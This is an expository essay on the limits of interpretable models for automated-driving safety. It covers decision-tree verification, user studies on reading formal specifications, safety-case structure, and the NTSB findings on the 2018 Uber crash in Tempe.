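To extend the braking proof to a whole tree, she repeats it for every leaf. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) state that the conditions along a path guarantee the output at its end, whatever the values of the inputs that the path doesn't test, and that each possible input follows exactly one path. So if a property holds at every leaf, it holds for every input. The work grows with the number of leaves rather than the number of possible inputs, which is infinite when the inputs include distances and speeds.

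A tree can still have many leaves. Each extra level of yes-or-no tests in a full binary tree doubles the number of leaves, so a tree of depth 10 has 1,024 and a tree of depth 30 has about 1.07 billion. A program that takes a millisecond per leaf would check the smaller tree in about a second and the larger one in about 12 days. A person who takes a minute per leaf would need about 17 hours for the smaller tree and 2,000 years for the larger one.

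Learned trees are rarely that full. Standard learning methods create a leaf only where some training examples end up, so a tree can't have more leaves than examples. VIPER needed a 769-node tree for Pong, with 385 leaves. The same program would check them in less than half a second, and the same person would take more than six hours.

She would probably also miss something. Suppose five of the 385 leaves are unsafe and she recognises each one with 90% probability. Her chance of finding all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so about four reviews in ten would leave at least one unsafe leaf in the planner.

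Some published trees do not send every input down exactly one path. Izza and colleagues point to learned trees in which some paths have contradictory conditions, so no input can follow them, and to a well-known example in which some inputs fit no path. Contradictory paths are harmless, and a program can quickly remove them. Inputs that fit no path are a more serious problem, because a planner that received one would have no action to take. An engineer should rule out such inputs before relying on a leaf-by-leaf proof.

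The leaf count also understates the work of checking a property that spans several decisions. The 31-node tree for simplified Pong has 16 leaves. A planner that runs ten times a second makes ten decisions in one second of driving, and over ten decisions a tree of that size could pass through 16¹⁰ sequences of leaves, or about 1.1 trillion. The solver still finished each Pong check in under five seconds, presumably because the ball's exact equations of motion exclude most sequences. Other drivers are less predictable than the ball, so the solver would be able to exclude fewer sequences.

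### Many trees and neural networks

Developers often improve accuracy by training many decision trees and adding their outputs. A person can follow any one tree, but the model's output depends on which leaf the input reaches in every tree. With 100 trees of 64 leaves each, there are 64¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, a number with 181 digits. Most are impossible because their conditions conflict, but finding the possible ones is hard.

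Checking an ensemble of decision trees can be as hard as solving Boolean satisfiability, because any satisfiability problem can be rewritten as a question about such an ensemble. A satisfiability problem is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause true. Satisfiability is NP-complete, which in practice means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every such problem.

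1. Build a small tree for each clause that outputs 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false.
2. Add up the outputs of all the trees.
3. Ask whether the total can ever equal the number of clauses.

A program that could always answer this question quickly could also solve every satisfiability problem quickly. When each clause has three terms, each tree needs at most three tests, so the difficulty comes entirely from combining the trees. A single tree avoids this difficulty because each input reaches only one leaf.

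A neural network can encode the same puzzle with one hidden unit per clause:

h = max(0, 1 − number of true terms in the clause)

This unit outputs 1 when its clause is false and 0 otherwise. The sum over all units is the number of false clauses, and the question is whether any input makes that sum zero. The inputs are yes-or-no values, like the 43 concepts that the second half of the traffic-sign model receives.

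These are worst cases, and a solver may handle a particular ensemble or network easily. But run times are hard to predict. In the comparison with VIPER, Reluplex's run times on a single network ranged from 12 seconds to more than an hour. An engineer who has to repeat the proof for every software release can't be sure that it will finish in time.

Some readable models resemble ensembles more than single trees. PDM-Closed chooses its path by comparing weighted scores for 15 simulated candidates, so a proof about its choice has to consider many sums at once. The pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues adds up risk scores that people can view as graphs. If every graph showed only one feature, an engineer could find the highest possible risk by adding the highest points of all the graphs. This method doesn't work once the model includes graphs for pairs of features, as this one does, because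 the feature value that gives the highest risk in one graph may give a lower risk in another.

*Glass-Box Automated Driving* (Bellone, Sell and Soe, 2025) proposes managing complexity by dividing the driving task into layers with different levels of detail. A long-range planner can search a simplified road map, while a short-range planner solves equations for how the car moves. This division could greatly reduce the work of checking. If three readable modules are decision trees with 1,000 leaves each, an engineer who checks them separately has 3,000 leaves to examine, but together they have a billion combinations.

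Checking modules separately works only if each one keeps to an agreed interface. Bellone and colleagues warn that if a route planner doesn't account for the car's physics, it may produce a path the car can't follow. Someone therefore has to specify which paths are acceptable and prove that the planner produces no others.

They expect developers to need extensive simulation and formal verification even with such a design. They consider a fully transparent driving model "likely impractical", partly because trees and rules may be too simple for dynamic traffic. Their position paper gives reasons for this view but includes no experiments that measure how far readable rules could go.

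### Conditions that a decision does not need

An engineer who wants to understand a single decision has to read only one path, which is the main reason people call trees interpretable. But a path can contain conditions that made no difference. Suppose a braking tree applies these tests in order:

1. Is there an object within 30 m? If not, hold speed.
2. Is the object moving? If not, brake.
3. Is the gap closing faster than 5 m/s? If so, brake. If not, hold speed.

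The car approaches a cyclist 20 m ahead, and the gap is closing at 8 m/s. The path reads "within 30 m, moving, closing faster than 5 m/s", and the car brakes. The tree also brakes for any stationary object within 30 m, so changing "moving" to "stationary" while keeping the other values fixed leaves the output the same. By the earlier definition, the movement input therefore has no causal link to the output here. Because the path still lists it as if it were a reason, an engineer who investigates the braking could waste time on how the car detects movement.

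This tree has the same shape as a textbook example that Izza and colleagues analyse, which predicts whether someone will read or skip an online post.

They also prove that the problem is unavoidable for some functions. For example, suppose a planner should brake if any of ten hazards is present. A tree has to test the hazards one at a time, so its longest path to "brake" lists nine absent hazards and one present hazard, although the present one is a sufficient reason to brake. Reordering the tests only changes which hazard comes last. Ten rules of the form "if this hazard is present, brake" would express the same policy without listing the absent hazards.

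Unneeded conditions are common. Izza and colleagues examined published trees from algorithms designed to make trees as small as possible for their accuracy, and between 55% and 75% of the paths had at least one unneeded condition. In a tree for tic-tac-toe, only two of the five conditions on one path were needed. For some trees trained on larger datasets, unneeded features outnumbered needed ones by more than seven to one.

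A short program can remove superfluous features from a path. It takes the features one at a time and lets each vary freely. If the tree could then reach a different output, the program keeps the feature. Otherwise, it drops it. Its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the tree and was negligible in the tests. The resulting explanation contains no superfluous features, but it isn't always the shortest possible one, which is much harder to compute.

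Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees aren't interpretable if interpretability means having short explanations. That seems too harsh, since a program can shorten the explanations almost instantly. But a person who reads a tree without such a program may misjudge what caused a decision. She also needs the full path for some tasks, such as changing the output at a leaf. For that she has to know exactly which inputs reach the leaf, and the shortened explanation also covers inputs that reach other leaves.

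The redundancy doesn't affect proofs, since the full conditions still guarantee the output. Izza and colleagues measured only the trees, so their study doesn't show how much the redundancy confuses people.

### How well people check specifications

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested whether people could interpret specifications written in temporal logic. They began with 25 papers that described such specifications as interpretable. Only three cited any social science in support, and none had asked anyone other than its authors to interpret the specifications.

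Their own experiment used signal temporal logic, the language in which Corso and Kochenderfer described simulated crashes. The 62 participants saw the starting position of a capture-the-flag game on a grid and a specification that limited how the blue team could move. They had to decide whether blue would win with every plan that met the specification. To win, blue had to reach the flag and bring it home without running into any of the red players, who never moved.

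In each of 30 cases, each participant judged whether the specification was valid, invalid because no plan could satisfy it, or invalid because it allowed blue to lose. Participants earned more for correct answers. The specifications appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees.

Participants answered 45% of the cases correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among three answers would give 33%, but half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%.

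Participants usually recognized valid specifications but were usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose, which is a dangerous kind of error. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A safety reviewer who did this would approve a planner after imagining one situation it handles well.

Participants did not do significantly better with the English text or the trees than with the formulas, although they preferred the text. This suggests that unfamiliar symbols were not the main obstacle. It also weakens the claim that decision trees are inherently readable, at least when the reader has to judge everything the tree allows.

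Participants who knew formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems, did somewhat better. But the 13 who rated themselves as familiar with these methods were very confident, and equally confident whether they were right or wrong. A safety team therefore could not use such a reviewer's confidence to decide which parts need a second look.

Siu and colleagues also summarise earlier experiments on people with training. Students on a course in specification and verification correctly interpreted the symbols of Z, another formal language, 89% of the time, logical implications 79% of the time, and partly specified operations 63% of the time. In other experiments, computer scientists trained in Z sometimes relied on the shortcuts people use in everyday language instead of the logic, particularly when the specification mentioned familiar things. Their years of experience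 predicted their accuracy better than their type of training did.

That finding matters for driving because nearly every variable has a familiar name. A reader who sees "pedestrian ahead" may reason about pedestrians in general instead of applying the rule as written. Familiar names can therefore interfere with checking logic, but they can also help people find false causes, as they did with the asthma mistake in the pneumonia model.

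### Searching for a losing plan

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in a follow-up also titled *STL*, tested whether people would do better if they had to work through examples. The 55 participants judged whether a specification would always make an agent on a grid win, meaning that it reached a target within 30 steps and stayed clear of stationary opponents. They answered either valid or invalid, so guessing would be right about half the time.

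A control group answered without drawing anything, while two other groups first had to draw routes as evidence. They had to draw three routes that met the specification and won before answering "valid", or one that met it and lost before answering "invalid". For one of these two groups, a program rejected any route that broke the specification.

| Group | Accuracy (mean and standard deviation) | Average time |
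|---|---|---|
| Answered without drawing routes | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes, no feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes, program checked them | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

Drawing routes roughly doubled the time taken without significantly improving accuracy. But after Hurley and colleagues excluded eight people who had given up, each group had only about 15 people. With groups this small, the true advantage of drawing routes with feedback could be anywhere from about −6 to +16 percentage points, so a useful benefit is still possible. The experiment also lasted only one session, while much of the evidence that such exercises help comes from courses that ran for a semester or more.

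The routes people drew show how they went wrong. In the group without feedback, 34% of the routes broke the specification. People who drew acceptable routes were more likely to answer correctly when the specification was valid, but more likely to answer incorrectly when it was invalid. They had found routes that obeyed the specification and won, and took these as evidence that every route that obeyed it would win. A driving engineer makes the same mistake if she concludes that a braking rule is safe after trying three gaps at which it works.

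The two experiments are good evidence that people can't tell whether a formal specification is safe just by reading it, but weaker evidence about professional assessors. Most participants came from the general public, they had never seen the task before, and a mistake cost them a dollar or two. Assessors would have more time, more experience of how vehicles fail and colleagues to check their work. However, the specifications were simple. Those in the follow-up had between 43 and 97 symbols, and every opponent stood still. A planner for a busy junction would be much harder to check.

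### What driving researchers have tested

The same kind of evidence is scarce for driving. Kuznietsov and colleagues list 22 papers on methods that are interpretable by design, only three of which include a user study. Only one of those studies examined in depth how explanations affected people, and its method depended on a dataset with specially written annotations. They found no user studies of readable models that monitor other software.

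The review's literature search ended in September 2023, so it doesn't include later work such as the CW-Net studies. Those studies tested whether people could predict what a car would do, not whether they could find a fault in a set of rules.

The lack of a user study hardly matters for properties that a solver has proved, such as those of GRIT, but it does matter when developers offer readability itself as a reason for confidence. Kuznietsov and colleagues add that analysing an interpretable system takes considerable AI expertise, which many people with an interest in its safety lack, and that even a transparent system can be too large to trace.

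Developers would also need a way to decide whether a model is readable enough. In *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026) note that interpretability has no accepted measure, so nobody can verify that a model meets an interpretability requirement. They propose requiring specific records instead, such as the training data, the steps used to prepare it and the function the model learned. In one demonstration, they used the records to recreate a simple linear regression in a spreadsheet.

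Such records would help an auditor reproduce a planner, but the auditor could still miss an unsafe leaf in a tree with thousands of them. It would be more direct to plant known faults in copies of a planner and count how many the reviewers find. Siu and colleagues did something close to this by including specifications that they knew allowed blue to lose.

### Choosing the property to prove

Supporters of transparent models can reasonably reply to these experiments that nobody has to read a thousand leaves if a solver can check them. A solver is also unaffected by fatigue or a bias towards answering "valid". On this view, a decision tree is valuable because its structure makes automated proof feasible.

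Under this reply, "readable" has to mean that the model's structure is manageable for a solver. Such a model may still be too large for people to follow, like the deep VIPER trees. Human understanding then matters mainly before and after the proof, when someone has to choose the property to prove, decide whether a counterexample is a real fault, and repair the model if it is.

The experiments apply most directly to choosing the property, because a property is itself a formal specification and the participants had to judge whether specifications guaranteed what they wanted. With automated proof, people do not have to read the tree, but they still have to read the property. The property is usually much shorter, which helps, but the specifications in the first experiment had only 17 to 49 symbols and people still misjudged most of those that allowed a loss.

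A planner can satisfy a formally proved property and still crash. Suppose an engineer asks a solver to prove that whenever the gap to a stationary lorry falls to 60 m at a closing speed of 20 m/s, the planner brakes at some point within the next second. The car in the earlier proof needs 43.3 m to stop from that speed, so it would stop in time if it braked at once. But a planner that waits the full second also satisfies the property, and by then the car has covered 20 m and has only 40 m left, so it hits the lorry. A planner that brakes for a tenth of a second and then releases the brakes satisfies the property too.

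The solver would correctly report that both planners pass. To fix the property, the engineer has to require the planner to brake within 0.8 seconds, which leaves 44 m, and to keep braking until the car stops. She will see the need only if she thinks of the late planner and the one that taps the brakes, and people in both experiments were bad at finding such cases.

Hurley and colleagues treat this as the difference between verification and validation. They cite software safety writer Nancy Leveson's claim that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, not implementation errors", but give no accident figures for this. The claim may fit learned models less well, since a network can misclassify a sign even when its requirements are sound, but it fits the lorry example, in which the planner does exactly what the property requires.

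Software can help people check the property as well as the model. Signal temporal logic can measure the margin by which a behaviour satisfies a specification, so a program could search for behaviours that only just satisfy it and show them to the engineer. For the lorry property, it might show her the planner that waits a full second, and she would see the crash. Hurley and colleagues suggest this approach but have not tested whether it makes people more accurate. Siu and colleagues suggest asking people to choose the valid specification from several, which might make them less likely to approve whatever they see.

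The engineer can instead give the solver the equations for the car's motion and have it try to prove that the car never hits the lorry, so she doesn't have to work out how soon the car must brake. This requirement is closer to what people want and far easier to judge than a rule about braking within a certain time. She still has to choose the deceleration and the delay, but she can measure both.

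Checking by software works best when people can state their aim precisely. Winning the grid game was such an aim, and Hurley and colleagues acknowledge that a program could have checked it. They contrast it with instructions such as "watch out for nearby cyclists". To turn that instruction into a property a solver can check, an engineer has to decide how close counts as nearby, how much room a cyclist needs at each speed, and what the car should do if a cyclist wobbles. A solver can prove that the planner respects the numbers she chooses, but not that they leave the cyclist enough room.

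## Whether validating a component validates the vehicle

Suppose an engineer chooses sensible numbers for cyclists, and a solver proves that the planner respects them. This validates one component of the car. Whoever approves the car for the road still needs reasons to believe that the whole vehicle is acceptably safe, and the proof can be only one of those reasons.

### How engineers build a safety case

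A safety case sets out those reasons in full. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides it into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the car stops for stationary obstacles". Evidence, such as a proof or a set of test results, establishes facts, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

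Engineers often draw safety cases as tree diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation. Each claim is called a goal, and the main goal is at the top. A strategy explains how smaller goals support a larger one, and a solution points to the evidence for a goal. Other boxes state context and assumptions. For the braking tree, the goal might be "the planner brakes early enough for a stationary obstacle", the strategy "check every leaf", and the solution "the solver's proof". One assumption would be that the car can brake at 6 m/s². A reviewer who rejects that assumption can see at once which goals depend on it.

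Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, present a general argument of this kind for machine-learning components. Its top goal is that the component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it within a defined context. Five supporting goals cover the specification, the data, the design, the measured performance and the component's operation after release. Costa de Araujo and colleagues applied this argument to their traffic-sign model and listed what the model's readable concept layer adds. The last column below gives examples of what people still have to find out by testing.

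| Goal | What the concept layer adds | What still needs testing |
|---|---|---|
| Developers have dealt with gaps in the specification | A description of each sign in named concepts | Whether the descriptions fit the signs on real roads |
| The training and test data are sufficient | No contribution listed | Whether the images represent real roads and weather |
| The design deals with weaknesses in performance | A readable middle layer, and rules that limit known errors | How often the opaque image network makes errors |
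| Tests demonstrate the required performance | Extra requirements for individual concepts | Whether the model meets them |
| Developers can detect and handle problems in operation | Rules that flag impossible combinations of concepts | How many errors the rules miss |

Costa de Araujo and colleagues list no contribution to the data goal, but they suggest that concept labels make it easier to analyse what the data cover.

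Because the model's concepts are readable, developers can set extra performance requirements for them, but they still have to run the model on photographs to check that it meets them. For an ordinary network, they can require a minimum recall and precision for roadwork signs. For the concept model, they can also require a minimum recall for each of the sign's four concepts, such as its red border. Suppose the model detects each concept in 99% of roadwork photographs. If the misses all occur in different photographs, it detects all four concepts together in only 96%. To guarantee 99% for the combination, the developers would have to require 99.75% for each concept or measure the combination directly.

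*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) similarly concludes that explanation methods are valuable in a safety case but cannot assure safety by themselves.

Even a complete argument of this kind covers only the component's requirements. Someone also has to show that meeting these requirements, together with those for the sensors, brakes and other software, makes the car safe. AMLAS, a method for building safety arguments about machine learning, starts from the system's safety requirements, so it doesn't cover that step either.

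Burton and Herd also say that reviewers deciding how far to trust a safety argument can doubt its context, its evidence or its inferences. In the braking example, the context includes the assumed deceleration, the evidence is the solver's proof, and the inference is that a car with this planner will not hit a stationary obstacle. Readability helps most with the evidence, which is already the strongest part, but the inference depends on parts of the car that the proof does not cover.

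### The gap between intention and specification

Burton and Herd use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend, which is often implicit and ambiguous, and what they explicitly specify. They trace it to unpredictable surroundings, to the complexity of the system and its interactions with people, and to the transfer of decisions from people to machines. A human driver can use context to work out what a vague instruction means, but the machine lacks that understanding.

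The traffic-sign study describes a hypothetical motorway assistant with the requirement "Roadwork signs shall be detected". Its designers want the driver to have time to take over, but neither this requirement nor the recall and precision targets derived from it specify a detection distance. The assistant could therefore score perfectly on photographs of signs but recognise signs on the road too late to be useful. At 30 m/s, recognising a sign from 50 m away gives the driver less than two seconds.

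Named concepts narrow the gap because they let people specify a sign in more detail than a class label does. But an engineer who reads a correct list of colours and shapes may not notice that it lacks a distance unless she thinks about what the driver needs.

*Complexity, uncertainty and the Safety of ML* gives a broader reason why a readable model is not enough to validate the vehicle. It says the safety of machine learning is hard to argue for because the task and its environment, the data, and the model are complex. Replacing a network with a short decision tree simplifies the model but not the driving environment.

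### How sound parts can make an unsafe car

Timing is a common source of trouble. Say the perception software reports an object within 0.2 seconds, the tracking software confirms it within another 0.2 seconds, and the brakes act within 0.5 seconds. All three meet their specifications. The engineer who repaired the braking tree allowed for the brakes but not for the other delays. At a closing speed of 20 m/s, the car needs

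33.3 + 20 × 0.9 = 51.3 m

to stop. The tree lets it continue until the gap falls to 44 m, so it hits the obstacle.

A vehicle with a sound component can also be unsafe because of how other drivers react. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s brakes to a halt because of a false alarm. A driver 15 m behind at the same speed takes one second to react, then brakes equally hard. She needs 20 m more road to stop than the car in front but has only 15 m more, so she hits it. A proof that the planner always brakes in time for obstacles ahead does not cover the car behind. Making the planner more sensitive could prevent some frontal crashes but cause additional rear-end crashes.

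A third problem arises when the car leaves its operational design domain. A proof that the planner brakes safely on dry roads protects people only if the car recognises when a road is wet and then slows down or stops driving autonomously. Another component has to do this, and the proof about the planner is no evidence that it works.

Engineers could predict each of these failures by examining the parts together. But Burton and Herd point out that some behaviour in a complex system emerges from the interactions between parts, and nobody can predict it just from knowing the parts and how they interact.

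### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo being tested by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 71 km/h with one operator on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

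| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
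| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected her in plenty of time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Its rules for predicting movement then turned this error into a dangerous one:

- When an object's classification changed, the software ignored its earlier positions and treated it as new.
- It predicted an object's path partly from its class. It generally expected vehicles and bicycles in a lane to follow that lane, and it treated unknown objects as stationary.
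- It did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from their measured movement, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

A person walking at 1.4 m/s covers almost 8 m in 5.6 seconds, enough to cross two lanes. Each time the software reclassified her, it lost the earlier positions that would have shown her moving towards the car's lane.

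The braking rules made matters worse. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required the car to decelerate at more than 7 m/s², or to increase its deceleration by more than 5 m/s² each second. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber added this pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If the danger remained after the pause, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision. If it would not, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually.

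In Tempe, the pause began 1.2 seconds before impact and ended with 0.2 seconds left. The car hit the woman at about 63 km/h.

The recorded speeds put the car just under 50 m from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before the crash, when it was travelling at 19.9 m/s. Uber's limits allowed braking to increase by 5 m/s² each second, up to a maximum of 7 m/s². Within those limits, the car needed roughly 42 m to stop. It could therefore have stopped in time if the software had correctly predicted her path 2.6 seconds before impact.

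The car was only about 22 m away 1.2 seconds before impact. Removing the pause alone would have helped little, because the system limited how quickly braking could build up. If braking had begun at once, the car would still have hit her at about 56 km/h. Uber later raised the limit to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 37 km/h.

All of these rules worked as Uber had designed them. A solver could have proved that the software discards an object's history when its class changes, and that it brakes whenever it predicts a collision it can prevent within its normal limits. Both properties could have held throughout the crash.

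### What the readable records revealed

The NTSB could explain the crash in this detail because the car separately recorded each object's classification, its predicted path and the planned response. Investigators could see that detection had succeeded and prediction had failed. They would have had much more trouble locating the failure in an end-to-end model that produced only a path.

Uber used what it learned to change the software. The new version keeps an object's history when its class changes, allows for pedestrians who cross between crosswalks, and brakes without the one-second pause. It also brakes hard even when braking can only make a crash less severe. When Uber simulated the Tempe crash with a September 2018 version, the car classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her. Since Uber ran the simulation itself on a crash it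 already knew about, the result shows that the company had repaired this fault, but not that it had found others like it.

Uber's engineers could have examined the prediction and braking rules before the crash. The company also knew that people crossed between crosswalks and trained its operators to expect them, partly with motorised dummies on a closed course. Operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians. This was a semantic gap, because the company trained its operators for a danger that its software's rules did not properly handle.

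In *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a contributor to a system-safety mailing list wrote that any hazard identification process should surely have exposed the unsuitable object categories. That seems right, although the fault is easier to see after the crash. A reviewer who read only the classifier's categories might have found them reasonable. To see the danger, she would have had to trace how the classifier, the predictor and the braking rules together handled a pedestrian.

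According to the NTSB, Uber's automated-driving group had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations handled safety as an additional duty and had no experience in safety management.

Experience on the road had not exposed the fault either. Uber's test cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times, and the city's records for that stretch of road showed no injured pedestrians in the previous ten years. If the trips were independent, the earlier mileage formula would give 95% confidence that a car injured a pedestrian there on fewer than about one trip in 17,000. That bound is far too weak for a fleet that drives the same road every day.

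### When an explanation arrives

In *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ward and Habli (2020) distinguish between understanding a system after it causes harm and understanding it well enough to prevent harm. In Tempe, the records helped investigators after the crash, but nobody had used the readable rules to prevent it.

Ward and Habli offer a reusable argument for the claim that a model is "sufficiently interpretable in the intended context". Developers have to fill in which model or system they mean, what kind of interpretability they need and what the context is. They then have to support the claim in these ways:

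1. The method is right. It provides the kind of understanding they need and is faithful enough to how the model works.
2. The context is right. The explanation reaches the people who need it, at the right time and in a place where they can use it.
3. The format is right. Those people can understand the explanation, and it is relevant to them.

Ward and Habli's worked example is a medical system made of two neural networks. One turns an eye scan into a map of the eye's tissues, and the other uses the map to suggest a diagnosis and referral. Clinicians normally work in similar steps, so they can follow the system's overall logic and inspect the map alongside each diagnosis. Ward and Habli accept this as system-level transparency, although nobody has interpreted either network. As with the traffic-sign model, a clinician might spot an error on the map but not know what caused it.

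For cars, they suggest that developers may need to provide an explanation only after an incident. This helps investigators, but pedestrians are safer if a safety engineer finds the fault before the test drive. Ward, in *Interpretability requirements*, distinguishes projects that mainly need to explain accidents, perhaps for legal reasons, from those that cannot permit an accident and need enough transparency to predict what the model will do. A driving company that claims its planner is interpretable should therefore state who has examined it, when, and what they were looking for.

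### Backup layers that fail together

Uber relied on the operator to step in when the software could not handle a situation. For about five of the last six seconds before the crash, she was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash.

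Uber had weakened this layer about five months before the crash by reducing the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency. It also listed the pedestrian's impaired crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

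Complacency makes it hard to judge each layer separately. The NTSB cites research showing that people become worse at noticing failures as automation fails less often. Suppose the software meets a situation it cannot handle once every 10,000 miles, and an alert operator misses one in 100 of these situations. Both then fail together once every million miles. If developers improve the software so that it fails only once every 50,000 miles, but the operator relaxes and misses one failure in ten, both fail together once every 500,000 miles, twice as often as before.

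Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever the test software was driving. Both systems used radar on the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritise between them if both gave commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its emergency braking switched on. The car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 versions of her movement and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. This evidence came entirely from the Volvo system's behaviour and did not require anyone to interpret its internal workings.

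Kuznietsov and colleagues propose a framework called SafeX that combines interpretable monitors for a driving system with explanations for its users. A monitor for the Tempe software could have counted how often an object's class changed. The classification changed more than five times in 4.4 seconds, and a rule to slow down after the third change would have triggered almost four seconds before impact. Engineers could read such a rule and prove that the program follows it.

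They would still have to test how the monitor affects the car. If the software often reclassifies bushes and road signs, the monitor would brake for those too. Uber had suppressed braking because of this kind of false alarm. The monitor would also miss a pedestrian whom the software consistently classified as a vehicle. Volvo's emergency braking did not depend on Uber's classifications, so it could have been a more independent check than a monitor that used the software's list of objects.

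### What standards and regulations require

The main international standards for road vehicles require a convincing safety argument. Costa de Araujo and colleagues describe how three of them apply to machine learning. ISO 26262 requires an argument that the system is functionally safe. ISO 21448 requires an argument that errors in a learned component's output will not lead to hazardous behaviour. ISO/PAS 8800 requires an argument that gives sufficient confidence that an AI component meets the requirements allocated to it.

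These descriptions do not require a developer to use an interpretable model. Under ISO 21448, for example, a developer could try to show that a separate braking system catches a network's errors before they cause harm. Costa de Araujo and colleagues present their readable concepts as a way to strengthen such an argument. They also criticize standards for giving too little guidance on how to argue that learned components are safe. Burton and Herd noted in 2023 that the industry had not agreed on which methods are sufficient.

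The proposed United Nations global technical regulation takes a similar approach, since developers need a safety case as well as tests and monitoring.

Ward and Habli report that legal scholars dispute the common view that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to an intelligible explanation of automated decisions, partly because the regulation's wording is imprecise. Even if the right exists, explaining a decision would not establish that it was safe.

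When NTSB reported in 2019 on the Tempe crash, the United States had no mandatory federal safety standards for automated driving systems. Developers could voluntarily submit a safety self-assessment, which the federal regulator did not have to approve. Arizona let companies test with an operator on board without applying for permission. NTSB recommended that the regulator require and evaluate self-assessments, that Arizona have experts review each company's plans for preventing crashes and managing inattentive operators, and that Uber complete its safety management system. None of these recommendations called for the driving software to be interpretable.
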